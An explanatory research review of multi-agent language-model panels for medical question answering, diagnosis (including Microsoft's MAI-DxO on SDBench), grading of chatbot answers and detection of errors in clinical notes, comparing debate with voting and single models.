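Qwen's panel finished with three votes for answer B on both the question about the infant's heart murmur and a question about a drug interaction. On the first, all three agents chose B in their separate analyses. On the second, two chose B and one chose C, but the dissenter switched to B after reading the report. A doctor who sees only the final votes has no reason to trust one answer more than the other.

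When Qwen's panel ended up unanimous on a US question, its final answer was right 89.8% of the time if the agents had agreed in their first votes, and 59.1% of the time if they had split two to one. The answer on the drug interaction, which followed a split, is therefore about four times as likely to be wrong as one the agents agreed on from the start.

Out of 1,000 unanimous final answers from this panel, about 835 were unanimous from the start and 165 became unanimous later. Roughly 85 of the 835 were wrong, as were roughly 70 of the 165. A clinician who reviewed only those 165 questions would see nearly half of the errors, even though the final votes show no disagreement.

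Dissenting agents gave up correct answers too easily. When the vote split two to one and the lone dissenter was right, it adopted the majority's wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. Dissenters who were wrong adopted the majority's answer in 63% to 78% of cases. Dissenters were thus slightly more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one, but the difference was too small to help much. This behavior is fairly close to what the theorem of Choi and colleagues assumes, which is that agents count answers and ignore arguments.

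To test whether this explains the loss, Nguyen and colleagues simulated the second vote on every question where the first vote was two to one. When right and wrong dissenters switched at the same rate, the AUROC was 54 to 57, about what they had observed. When only wrong dissenters switched, the AUROC was 61 to 68, with almost the same number of panels ending unanimous. Agreement can therefore increase and still be informative, as long as agents with good reasons keep their answers.

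Neither using different models nor sharing full analyses helped much. When three different models answered the Vietnamese questions, their first votes were unanimous much less often, and the unanimous answers were right 86.3% of the time. After consultation, that figure dropped to 73.5%, and the AUROC fell from 68.1 to 57.4. Consultation raised the accuracy of the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 47.5% to 63.1%, but the panel as a whole scored 69.7%, less than the 71.9% that Qwen achieved alone with self-consistency. When the agents read one another's full analyses instead of a short report, the AUROC still fell from 63.3 to 55.3, so the brevity of the report was not the main problem.

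Wang and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in a medical system that searches for evidence over several rounds. Agreement in the first round helped to identify errors, but agreement at the end did not. That system stops as soon as its agents agree, which partly explains the result. In the newer experiment, every panel had exactly one round of consultation, whether or not it already agreed. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) offer the general explanation that a procedure that pushes agents towards consensus filters out informative disagreements.

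### When to refer a question to a clinician

Nguyen and colleagues advise developers to record the votes before any exchange between the agents and to use those votes to decide which questions to refer to doctors. Without referrals, Qwen's panel has an error rate of 16.7% on the US questions. If it refers one question in five, the error rate among the rest falls to 10.2% when the first votes decide which questions to refer, but only to 15.5% when the final votes do. A hospital that relied on the final votes would send a fifth of the questions to its doctors and improve safety very little.

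The same votes can save computation. A system that stops if the first three analyses agree, and otherwise consults, came within 0.4 points of the full procedure's accuracy with 4.5 to 7.0 calls per question, depending on the model and the questions. A second system draws five independent samples and consults only if fewer than four agree. It was generally more accurate than consulting on every question, but on the US questions it was no better than self-consistency alone. Its only clear gain over self-consistency in six comparisons was two points, with the smallest model on the Vietnamese questions.

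Other signals of doubt vary in quality. Agreement among five self-consistency samples did best, with an AUROC of 74 to 78 on the US questions. Agreement between direct answers from two different models, which takes only two calls, scored 63 to 70 on the same questions. The complexity rating from MDAgents scored 48 to 53, no better than chance, so a low rating is no reason to skip a doctor's review. The chance-level score is consistent with the finding that the moderator often chooses a suitable team, since a question can call for a team and still get a correct answer.

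Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026) presents a proposal by Farhad Abtahi and colleagues for hospitals to run several models side by side instead of looking for one best answer. They argue that clinicians should see when the models disagree, because disagreement may be more useful to them than consensus. The proposal is conceptual, but the results on first votes support its central idea.

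A rule that refers questions when the agents' first votes disagree would miss those on which every agent starts with the same wrong answer. Qwen's agents did so on 8.2% of the US questions, about half as many as the panel finally got wrong. The experiment also covered only one round of consultation, with models of at most 70 billion parameters and Qwen's reasoning mode switched off. Today's leading models are far stronger and might defend a correct minority answer better, so these figures shouldn't be applied to them without a new test. Developers can use first votes to run that test, and recording them takes no extra work.

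### Agreeing for conflicting reasons

Agents that choose the same answer may also have incompatible reasons for it. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) give the example of a patient with a dangerously slow heartbeat. Three agents all recommend atropine, the correct first treatment. One says that the drug stimulates beta-1 receptors, another that it blocks M2 muscarinic receptors, and the third that it inhibits the enzyme acetylcholinesterase. Only the second explanation is right, and inhibiting the enzyme would tend to slow the heart further. All three agents would get full marks on an examination, but a doctor who asked them about a related drug could get dangerous advice from two of them.

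To measure the problem, Wang and Yang had three copies of Qwen2.5-72B debate for one round in Du's format. They used 500 MedQA questions and 499 from MedThink-Bench, a harder set with up to ten options per question. When agents gave the same answer, a program split their explanations into steps, looked for contradictions between the steps, and scored how similar they were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

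On MedThink-Bench, contradictions fell from 14.4% of matched steps before the debate to 5.4% afterwards, but similarity also fell, from 0.801 to 0.769. The agents appeared to drop conflicting statements without adopting a shared line of reasoning. They also covered 8.6 percentage points less of the reasoning that medical experts had written for each question than agents that never debated did. Accuracy did not change.

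The evidence for this illusion is weaker than the name suggests. On MedQA, debating agents' reasoning was about as well aligned as that of agents that voted independently. On MedThink-Bench, the effect was modest with Qwen and large with Llama-3.3-70B, but the Llama test used only 100 questions. The analysis also excluded the roughly 15% of questions in the Qwen tests that had no majority answer after debate. If all of these counted as contradictory, contradictions would be more common after debate than in independent votes. The automatic score correlated only weakly (0.26) with the judgements of three medically trained raters. The atropine example is convincing evidence of what can go wrong, but the measurements don't establish how often it happens.

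Wang and Yang propose a stricter debate format. Each agent must state a specific claim, name the medical fact or guideline behind it, and say whether it agrees with a particular claim by another agent. It may change its answer only if it finds an error in its own reasoning or sees a better-supported claim. On MedThink-Bench, similarity after debate rose to 0.914 with this format. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower with Qwen and 6 points lower with Llama, although neither difference was statistically significant. The format may still help a doctor check the advice, because each claim comes with a fact or guideline to look up.

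### Panels that did better than a vote

One method avoids the pressure to conform because its agents never revise their answers. In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026), Zhan, Zhou and Zhang had up to five different open models answer a question independently and then grade all the answers, including their own, from 0 to 5. A sound argument for the correct answer earns 4 or 5, and a fundamental misunderstanding earns 0. The models don't see the answer key when they grade. The method selects the answer with the highest average grade, even if only one model gave it.

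The best combination used four models and averaged 82.0% over three sets of medical questions. The strongest single model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B, averaged 77.7%, and the best majority vote averaged about 79%. The experimenters picked the best combination after seeing the test results, which inflates its score somewhat. But when they used all five models instead of selecting a combination, grading still scored 81.4%, compared with 75.4% for voting. Barring agents from grading their own work made almost no difference, so the gain doesn't come from agents favouring their own work.

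This is good evidence that models can recognise sound medical reasoning, but weaker evidence about debate, because the models don't reply to criticism. Part of the gain probably comes from giving weak models less influence. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model averaged only 43.7% alone, yet its vote counted as much as any other. Grading reduces that problem because models with better answers also received higher grades on average. However, grading with five models takes 30 calls per question, compared with five for a vote. Zhan and colleagues did not test whether the strongest model would have done as well by answering 30 times and taking a vote among its answers, which is the comparison a hospital with access to one very good model would need.

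In *Model confrontation and collaboration* (Cell Reports Medicine, January 2026), Sun, Hong and colleagues had different language models criticise one another's reasoning, reflect on their own and revise over several rounds. The system scored 92.6% on MedQA and 84.8% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts.

Those scores are high, but single models now come close. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.5% in *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, and Llama-3.3-70B reached 91.7% with self-consistency in the Vietnamese group's tests. The questions differed, so the scores can't be used to rank the systems, but they show that a score of about 92% is not in itself evidence that debate helps.

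In tests beyond multiple choice, the system wrote long answers to medical questions, which physicians and laypeople both rated above those of every individual model and of Med-PaLM 2, a specialised medical model from Google. In simulated consultations, it also did better at taking a patient's history, and its first-choice diagnosis was right 80% of the time. Since long answers are hard to put to a vote, a suitable comparison would be a single strong model that drafts several answers and merges them. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether the extra computation accounts for some of the improvement.

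### What examination questions leave out

The writer of an examination question has already done much of a doctor's work by supplying the relevant facts, leaving out most irrelevant ones, and narrowing the answers to a short list with exactly one best choice. According to *A Multidisciplinary Team–Based Large Language Model Framework for Predicting Postoperative Neurological Complications*, such questions poorly capture the ambiguity, incomplete information and reasoning over time found in clinical practice.

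An examination question about the warfarin case from the beginning of this report would state that the patient takes warfarin and has just been prescribed co-trimoxazole, and it would list an early blood test among the options. A real patient might mention only the urinary infection. The doctor has to think to ask about other medicines, notice that the answer matters, and arrange the test without a list of options. A panel that has learned only to choose among options has not shown that it can do any of this. Microsoft's panel for difficult diagnoses comes closer, because its agents have to request the findings step by step.

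Examinations and the AUROC also count every mistake equally, so recommending a slightly inferior antibiotic counts as much as missing a dangerous bleed. A hospital would want to refer a question more readily when an error could kill the patient. Whether referral helps also depends on the clinician, who may be short of time or inclined to trust a confident report. None of the multiple-choice experiments had a doctor review the referred questions, so they show which questions a panel should refer but not how many errors a doctor would correct.

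## Microsoft's five-role panel for difficult diagnoses

Microsoft researchers built a diagnostic test that opens with a few sentences about a patient and requires the doctor or AI system taking it to ask for everything else. They also built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a panel of AI agents, to take the test. Nori, Daswani and colleagues described both in a June 2025 preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. The journal *Science* published a new version in October 2026, with a newer model and additional cases.

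Press coverage focused on the comparison with doctors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reported that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. That comparison is little evidence that debate helps, because a single model without the panel also beat the physicians easily.

### Patients who reveal only what someone asks for

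The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) uses 304 cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The journal selects cases that are difficult and instructive. In one, a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around her tonsils, and antimicrobial drugs have not relieved her symptoms. At each turn, the doctor or AI system can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

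A gatekeeper, another language model with access to the full case file, answers the requests. It gives test results without interpreting them and rejects vague orders such as "blood work". If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper invents a result that fits the rest of the case. Nori and colleagues first had it reply that the result was not available, but this revealed which lines of inquiry the original doctors had not followed.

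SDBench also adds up what each diagnosis would cost. A series of questions counts as one $300 physician visit, and asking more questions after a round of tests starts a new visit. Test prices come from the 2023 price list of a large US health system. OpenAI's o3 model then judges the proposed diagnosis against the published one on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct because treatment would be largely the same.

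### Five doctors played by one model

In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and revises it after every finding. Dr. Test-Chooser chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between these diagnoses. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests when they would be equally informative and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little. Dr. Checklist makes sure the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent. After discussing the case, the panel agrees to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

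Nori and colleagues published the transcript of one case, that of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swollen legs and thickened tissue around her heart, blood vessels and kidneys. After 15 questions, the panel's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, followed by Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which certain immune cells build up in the tissues, and then lymphoma. The panel ordered a cheap blood test for the antibody IgG4. After the level came back normal, the panel moved Erdheim-Chester disease to first place and IgG4-related disease to third.

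Dr. Hypothesis's instructions call for Bayesian updating. This multiplies the probability of each diagnosis by the chance of seeing the new result if that diagnosis were true, then rescales the products so that they add up to 100%. The transcript gives only the ranking, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the three diagnoses start at 50%, 30% and 20%, and a normal IgG4 level occurs in 30% of patients with the first disease and 90% of patients with either of the others. After a normal result, the products are 0.15, 0.27 and 0.18, which rescale to 25%, 45% and 30%, so the first disease falls from most likely to least likely. A test that is equally likely to be normal under all three diagnoses would leave the probabilities unchanged, so Dr. Test-Chooser should avoid it.

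Dr. Challenger's part in this exchange was small. Before the blood test, it noted that signs of bone disease could favour Erdheim-Chester disease, but agreed that the blood test should come first because it was quicker and cheaper. In the next round, it warned that a biopsy might point to lymphoma and again supported the plan. Both alternatives were already on Dr. Hypothesis's list. The biopsy and X-rays then showed findings typical of Erdheim-Chester disease.

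### What the panel adds to a single model

The preprint used o3 for its main results. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that the 2026 version used GPT-5 and takes its figures from the researchers' public manuscript. Costs in the table are averages per case. "Budgeted" panels received the estimated price of each test before ordering it and could cancel.

| Version | Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Cost |
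|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| 2025 | o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| 2025 | o3 panel, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| 2025 | o3 panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| 2025 | Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 2026 | Physicians with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| 2026 | GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| 2026 | GPT-5 panel, budgeted | 80.9% | $2,241 |
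| 2026 | GPT-5 panel, no budget | 83.2% | $5,430 |

Beating physicians is weak evidence for a panel, because single models also do it. In the 2026 results, the panel beat physicians with references by 47 percentage points, and GPT-5 alone beat them by 43. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another Science study, which found that OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians at diagnostic reasoning, including on real emergency cases.

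With o3, the panel without a budget correctly diagnosed about ten more of the 304 cases than the single model did, a difference that was not statistically significant. With GPT-5, it correctly diagnosed about 13 more. Weaker models gained more, and the models in the preprint improved by an average of 11 percentage points. Nori and colleagues suggest that keeping an explicit list of diagnoses and choosing tests systematically helps weaker models with reasoning they struggle to do unaided.

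The preprint's highest score, 85.5%, came from running several panels independently and having another panel choose among their diagnoses. This method correctly diagnosed about 21 more cases than o3 alone, a significant difference, but o3 had only one attempt at each case. A fairer comparison would also combine diagnoses from several o3 attempts, just as discussion-style debate has to be compared with a majority vote.

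The panel reduced costs much more than it improved accuracy. With GPT-5, it cut the cost of tests and visits by 35% without a budget and by 73% with one, and was still slightly more accurate than the single model. Running the models cost only about $0.15 per case in the preprint, so the extra computation, which is a drawback of debate on examination questions, hardly matters here.

However, the savings may come from better instructions rather than debate. The preprint's prompt for the single model did not mention cost and included the sentence "Make sure to ask for enough questions and tests to reach a diagnosis." The panel had a role devoted to saving money and a limit of three tests per turn. A single agent told to rank its diagnoses, look for cheaper tests and order at most three per turn might save as much, but the preprint did not test one. Microsoft has since released the benchmark's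 code on the project page, *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, so other researchers can now try this with any model.

### What the challenger is meant to do

A case in the 2026 paper, retold by DoNews, illustrates the mistake Dr. Challenger is supposed to prevent. Over several months, a patient had repeated falls, weak legs and easy bruising. The patient also had bleeding gums and had lost some teeth. Working alone, GPT-5 focused on nerve damage, ordered a series of tests and settled on a combination of factors, missing the cause. The panel connected the bleeding gums and lost teeth with the patient's gastric bypass and a diet that rarely included fruit. It identified scurvy as a possible cause, and a blood test for vitamin C confirmed the diagnosis.

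Nerve damage could explain the weak legs but not the bleeding gums. A good critic would point this out and keep the panel from settling on a diagnosis that leaves important symptoms unexplained. DoNews uses this hypothetical example to explain the role, so it is not evidence that Dr. Challenger made the decisive objection in the case.

In another case, the preprint credits a different role, Dr. Hypothesis. A patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison inside the hospital in the first round. The panel asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis. The total cost was $795.

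Nori and colleagues read several cases in which o3 and its panel disagreed. They found that the panel often looked for evidence against its first idea and changed course, while o3 alone seemed to stick with its first impression. They attribute this difference to Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger together.

The preprint does not show whether a panel without Dr. Challenger would have done just as well. It has no ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and leaves the rest unchanged, for any of the five roles. Its variants differ in whether the panel may ask questions or order tests, whether it sees prices, and whether several panels work in parallel. It also compares ordering tests in batches with ordering them one at a time, which made no difference to accuracy on the 56 newest cases.

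A critic may still help more in SDBench than on examination questions, because an objection can lead the panel to ask a question or order a test that brings in new information. For example, if the critic asks why the gums are bleeding, the panel can ask what the patient eats.

### From the benchmark to a hospital

In the preprint, the physicians worked under conditions unlike their normal practice. Microsoft recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They typed questions to the gatekeeper, averaged under 12 minutes per case, and could not use search engines, other online sources or language models. The best of them solved 41% of cases. The doctors saw only the 56 most recent cases, but the o3 panel without a budget scored 83.9% on the same cases, so the choice of cases does not explain the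 gap.

Nori and colleagues answer that the doctors could have found the published cases by searching. They also acknowledge that generalists might normally refer such patients to specialists, and that no single doctor could be expected to master the whole range of cases. They ask whether AI systems should instead be compared with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. The 2026 version partly addressed these concerns by giving physicians textbooks and online references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), this raised their score from 22% to 36%, but the comparison still involved only individual doctors. A specialist team would be a more relevant comparison, because hospitals already use one for cases like these.

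The journal's cases also exclude healthy people and those with harmless complaints, so false alarms could not be measured. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone with a headache would not lose points on this benchmark, but it could put many real patients through needless scans and biopsies. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call for tests on everyday patients.

The published version added 325 emergency department cases, which were more typical than the journal's. The panel scored about 80% on them and physicians scored 47%, a much smaller gap than on the journal's cases. These results are better evidence that the system can handle ordinary illness. But the press reports compare the panel only with physicians on this set, so they don't show how much the panel improved on GPT-5 alone.

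Unlike real patients, the simulated ones answer every question clearly and get their test results immediately. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. But the test results it invents may be unrealistically clear, because it has access to the correct diagnosis when it writes them. In the Erdheim-Chester case, it invented the IgG4 level, the biopsy and the X-rays, all of which pointed to one disease. Real results are often ambiguous or misleading, and the review for leaked answers doesn't settle whether the invented ones are realistic.

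The AI judge is a smaller concern. It might favour diagnoses from a panel that runs on the same model, so Microsoft's own physicians regraded 56 of the panel's diagnoses and 56 by doctors. They disagreed with the judge on five of the 112, and thought it had been too strict in four of those. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.70 for the panel's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. Errors of this size could affect a difference of a few points between the panel and a single model, but not the gap between the panel and the doctors.

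The cost estimates are rougher. They leave out the risk and discomfort of a biopsy, the wait for results and whether a hospital can do the test. Nori and colleagues defend them as a first approximation that applies equally to every participant.

Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has not announced a start date. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. DoNews reports that the study will look at triage, the decision about who needs care first. Google has already tried its own system, AMIE, with 98 patients at the same hospital. They described their symptoms to it in text conversations before their appointments, while doctors supervised live. Microsoft's study should show how well MAI-DxO performs with real patients, but a comparison with physicians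 alone won't show whether the five roles work better than a single model on its own.

### Letting clinicians interrupt the debate

A clinician could also act as the challenger and correct the agents while they are still discussing a case. *Within the MDT Room* (Kuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MDTRoom, a system for doing this in rare-disease cases. It is named after the multidisciplinary team meetings in which hospital specialists discuss a patient.

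Kuai and colleagues began by having eight clinicians, including a veterinarian and a specialist in oral medicine, try an existing debate system on rare-disease cases, and then interviewed them. All eight had trouble following which agent had concluded what, and on which evidence. Seven considered disagreement between agents clinically useful but hard to spot in the long transcript. One pointed out that a dissenting doctor in a real meeting interrupts the conversation, while the agents' conflicting views appeared in neighbouring paragraphs that looked the same.

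The agents' speed was another problem. One clinician said that by the time she noticed an agent had misread a test, it had already made several suggestions based on the mistake. A second clinician wanted to give a laboratory result to a single agent, so that only the relevant line of reasoning would change.

MDTRoom replaces the transcript with three linked views that show the patient's data, the evidence behind each claim, the changing list of diagnoses and the conflicts between agents. The design would let clinicians pause or stop an individual agent and send data to the one that needs it. After an intervention, the system should highlight what changed and keep the earlier discussion for comparison. This would also preserve the agents' early disagreements, which helped to identify wrong answers in the experiments on examination questions before consultation hid the disagreements.

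In a user study, Kuai and colleagues found that MDTRoom helped clinicians understand the agents' reasoning better, made them more engaged and reduced their mental effort. These results are useful for a tool that busy doctors would have to supervise, but a doctor who follows a debate closely can still accept a wrong conclusion or overrule a correct one.

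## Debating agents as graders of text and checkers of clinical notes

Agents can also debate an existing text, such as a chatbot's answer or a doctor's note, to score it or find its mistakes. A reliable grader of this kind could supply the judgements for RLAIF, or check records that no doctor has time to reread. But to find out whether a grader is reliable, developers have to compare its verdicts with ones they already trust, which usually come from people.

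### A panel of raters for chatbot answers

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had language models discuss pairs of chatbot answers to 80 open-ended questions. In the main tests of this 2023 system, two agents with different personas each spoke twice and scored both answers from 1 to 10. The personas included a member of the general public and a critic.

The agents could talk in three ways. In the one-by-one method, each agent read everything said before its turn. In simultaneous talk, all the agents wrote at once, as in Du's procedure, so no agent gained from speaking first or last. The third method was also simultaneous, but the agents read only another model's summary of each round. At their best settings, all three methods reached accuracy of 60.0% to 62.5%. Personas improved the results, but extra rounds did not.

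In one discussion, three agents compared two lists of ways to deal with stress. Alice preferred the second list because it was more detailed. Bob asked whether the brevity of the first might be an advantage, and the third agent found the two equally valuable. Alice kept to her view, but the verdict in the last message was a tie. No fact could have settled which list was better, so the only available standard was what human readers preferred.

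The experiment's standard was the majority verdict of three human raters on each question. With GPT-3.5, a single grader matched the verdict 53.7% of the time, an average over separate graders with different personas matched it 55.5% of the time, and the debating panel matched it 60.0% of the time. With GPT-4, the figures were 60.8%, 61.5% and 63.8%. Individual human raters matched it 71.7% of the time on average, but this figure is inflated because each rater had a vote in the verdict.

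The panel therefore beat simple averaging by fewer than four questions with GPT-3.5 and about two with GPT-4. After correction for chance agreement, its lead was only 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Grading all 80 pairs cost $12.30 with the GPT-4 panel, $2.90 with a single GPT-4 grader and $90 with people.

When Chan and colleagues gave every agent the same persona, the GPT-3.5 panel scored 53.8%, no better than a single grader. They concluded that diverse personas are essential. But they had also switched off the randomness in the models' word choice, so agents with the same persona had almost nothing to make them differ. Identical personas might do less harm if the agents varied for other reasons.

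### Discussion or a vote among graders

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, compared debate with a majority vote on a larger scale. Seven copies of a model judged each item, read the debate so far and revised their verdicts for up to ten rounds, stopping early if they all agreed. The tests paired several small or medium-sized models with six sets of judging and reasoning tasks, for 22 combinations in all.

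Debate beat a seven-agent vote in 15 of 22 combinations, lost in six and tied in one. The average gain was only 0.3 points, because some losses were large. On one reasoning test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.8% with a vote and 74.0% with debate. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model on most of the tasks, did better with debate on all six sets, by an average of 2.1 points. Stronger models may be better at recognising a good argument, but the debates also used more computation than the votes.

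Hu and colleagues also prove that debate is more accurate than a majority vote. Their result seems to contradict the theorem of Choi and colleagues because the two proofs make different assumptions about how agents use the answers they read. Choi's agents only count the answers, while Hu's weigh how well each one fits competing interpretations of the task. Hu's proof also assumes that at least one agent begins with a response that fits the right interpretation best, so sound reasoning has extra influence from the start. It further assumes that agents' responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed, which may fail if they copy one another or share a bias. The six losses suggest that real agents often don't meet these conditions.

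The "stability detection" in the title is a rule for ending debates early. After each round, a program counts how many of the seven judges were right on each item, fits a curve to the counts, and measures the largest gap between that round's cumulative curve and the previous round's. For example, if the judges' accuracy was below one half on 40% of items after one round and on 43% after the next, the gap at that point would be 0.03. Debate stops when the largest gap has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. With this rule, debates ended after two to eight rounds, and accuracy fell by at most about one point.

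The program needs the correct verdicts to count how many judges were right. A developer could use the rule to choose a number of rounds on labelled examples, but not to decide whether the judges of a new, unlabelled text have finished. On one set of tasks, the seven judges tended to be all right or all wrong after two rounds of revision, so a unanimous verdict was weak evidence that it was correct, as with the medical panels.

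### Whether discussion removes a grader's biases

Average accuracy can hide systematic errors. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion reduces these errors. Over three rounds, a judge scored two answers, a critic challenged the scores, and the judge kept or revised them.

The experimenters then repeated the process with a change that shouldn't affect the verdict. They swapped the order of the answers, made one answer longer without improving it, told the agents that most people preferred one answer, or had the agents reason about the question before assessing the answers. They measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

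When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, its consistency after a swap fell from 82.1% before the debate to 71.5% after one round, and was 71.7% after three. Consistency fell in the first round for all nine judge-critic pairings, with all four changes and on both question sets. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurements. The critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree, so some verdicts may have changed only because the judge gave in to the critic. Consistency would also fall if debate made verdicts more erratic without increasing their bias toward the first or the longer answer. A consistent judge can also be wrong, and the consistency score does not measure agreement with the human preferences that came with one of the two sets. A developer would still have to compare the verdicts with people's choices.

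The choice of critic also matters. With a critic built to ignore the order of the answers, GPT-4o mini's consistency when the answers were swapped rose from 79.3% without debate to 83.1% after three rounds. Another safe option was to have several models judge independently, then have a "meta-judge" read their judgements and either pick one or write its own. The meta-judge's consistency was usually within about two points of a single judge's.

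### Two agents with different medical sources

Finding an error in a clinical note is a more definite task than judging which of two answers is preferable. The experiments on notes use the part of the MEDEC benchmark that consists of short case descriptions adapted from examination questions. Medical experts planted an error in about half of them, usually by replacing a diagnosis, treatment or other key term with a plausible wrong one. The labels come from their record of these changes. Of the 597 test notes, 311 contain an error, so a grader that flagged every note would be right 52% of the time. Two physicians who tried the task scored about 81% and 69%.

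Maiga, Shah and Yilmaz (2025), in *Error Detection in Medical Note through Multi Agent Debate*, gave two GPT-4o agents the same note and had one consult the Mayo Clinic website and the other WebMD. Each agent wrote an argument, read its opponent's and replied. A third GPT-4o agent, which saw neither the note nor the websites, judged the arguments. The researchers limited each argument to 300 words because the judge favoured longer ones regardless of their substance.

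In one case, the note listed a woman's painful, fast-growing leg ulcer as a venous ulcer, which results from poor circulation. The Mayo Clinic agent objected that the dead tissue and purplish border didn't fit, and noted that the patient's Crohn's disease is associated with pyoderma gangrenosum, an inflammatory skin disease. The WebMD agent saw signs of poor circulation but also suggested pyoderma gangrenosum. The judge declared the note incorrect. Since both agents had doubted the diagnosis, a vote would also have flagged it.

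On 500 notes, the debate scored 78.8%, compared with 72.6% for a single agent using Mayo Clinic and 70.2% for one using WebMD. A discussion among four agents in other roles scored 74.6%, and its difference from the debate was not statistically significant. Running the debate once on all 500 notes cost about $30, compared with $5 for a single agent. The system did worst on pregnancy cases, at 71.4%, because it misread vital signs that are normal during pregnancy.

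### One note through both rounds

*BLUEmed* (You, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two websites but adds a more elaborate search, evidence for the judge and a final set of rules. One example in the agents' instructions concerns a 24-year-old woman who develops headaches, vomiting and palpitations after drinking beer. She has recently taken an antimicrobial drug for a genitourinary infection, and according to the note, a culture found *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, the cause of gonorrhoea. The correct organism is *Trichomonas vaginalis*, because metronidazole, the usual drug for that parasite, can cause this reaction with alcohol. The following debate about the note is invented but follows BLUEmed's procedure.

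A model first splits the note into three to five search queries. The system searches by meaning, by exact words and on the live websites, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each search adds its weight divided by (60 + the passage's rank) to a passage's score. A passage that ranks second in all three searches scores 1/62, or 0.016, while one that ranks first by meaning but is missing from the other two scores 0.5/61, or 0.008. Each expert receives the five best passages from its own website.

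In the first round, the Mayo Clinic expert finds a passage about metronidazole and alcohol. It labels the note incorrect, names *Neisseria gonorrhoeae* as the wrong term and proposes *Trichomonas vaginalis* instead. The WebMD expert has passages about gonorrhoea, sees no conflict with the culture result and labels the note correct. If both had reported the same error and correction, or no error, the system would have skipped the second round.

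In the second round, the WebMD expert insists that a culture is direct evidence of the infection. The Mayo Clinic expert replies that gonorrhoea doesn't explain the reaction to beer, but treatment for trichomonas would.

The judge then reads all four arguments and up to five passages from each of the two websites, but not the note. You et al. withheld the note so that the judge wouldn't form its own opinion before weighing the evidence. The judge checks each expert's claims against the other expert's website, finds support for the link between metronidazole and alcohol, and declares the note incorrect. Because the judge can't read the note, it would probably miss a clue that both experts had overlooked.

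Finally, a set of rules can cancel the flag. One rule requires at least one expert to have named both a wrong term and its replacement. The Mayo Clinic expert did so here, so the flag stays. If that expert had only said that the infection didn't fit the symptoms, the system would have marked the note correct. Under another rule, the system treats culture results as correct when no expert has named a replacement, but in this note the culture result is the error.

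### Whether the gain comes from debate or from the sources

Both systems used GPT-4o on notes from the same collection. The table shows accuracy with worked examples in the prompt.

| Set-up | Maiga and colleagues | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no website | 69.7% | not tested |
| One agent, Mayo Clinic | 72.6% | 57.3% |
| One agent, WebMD | 70.2% | 59.0% |
| One agent, both websites | not tested | not tested |
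| Debate, no websites | not tested | 55.9% |
| Full system, both websites | 78.8% | 69.1% |

Neither experiment included a single agent with access to both websites, so neither can show that debate improved on simply reading more. Maiga and colleagues attribute the gain to combining the two perspectives through debate, but their results would look the same if the gain came entirely from the information on the second website.

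The BLUEmed results show that debate without sources was not enough. Without sources or worked examples, debate caught 87% of the errors but also flagged roughly 226 of the 286 correct notes. Retrieved evidence may have helped the full system reject imaginary errors. The final rules could also explain part of the improvement, since most of them change a flag to a verdict of "correct", and You and colleagues did not test the system without them. They describe the experts as presuming that a note is correct, but the printed instructions tell the experts not to. Whether the experts presume this could strongly affect how many notes they flag.

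The choice of model and prompt mattered about as much as the set-up. BLUEmed scored only 61.5% with GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-4o. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, its score fell from 69.2% to 53.9% when the prompt included worked examples. The single agents in the 2025 experiment did better than BLUEmed's full system, so it is hard to attribute a gain of a few points to any one component.

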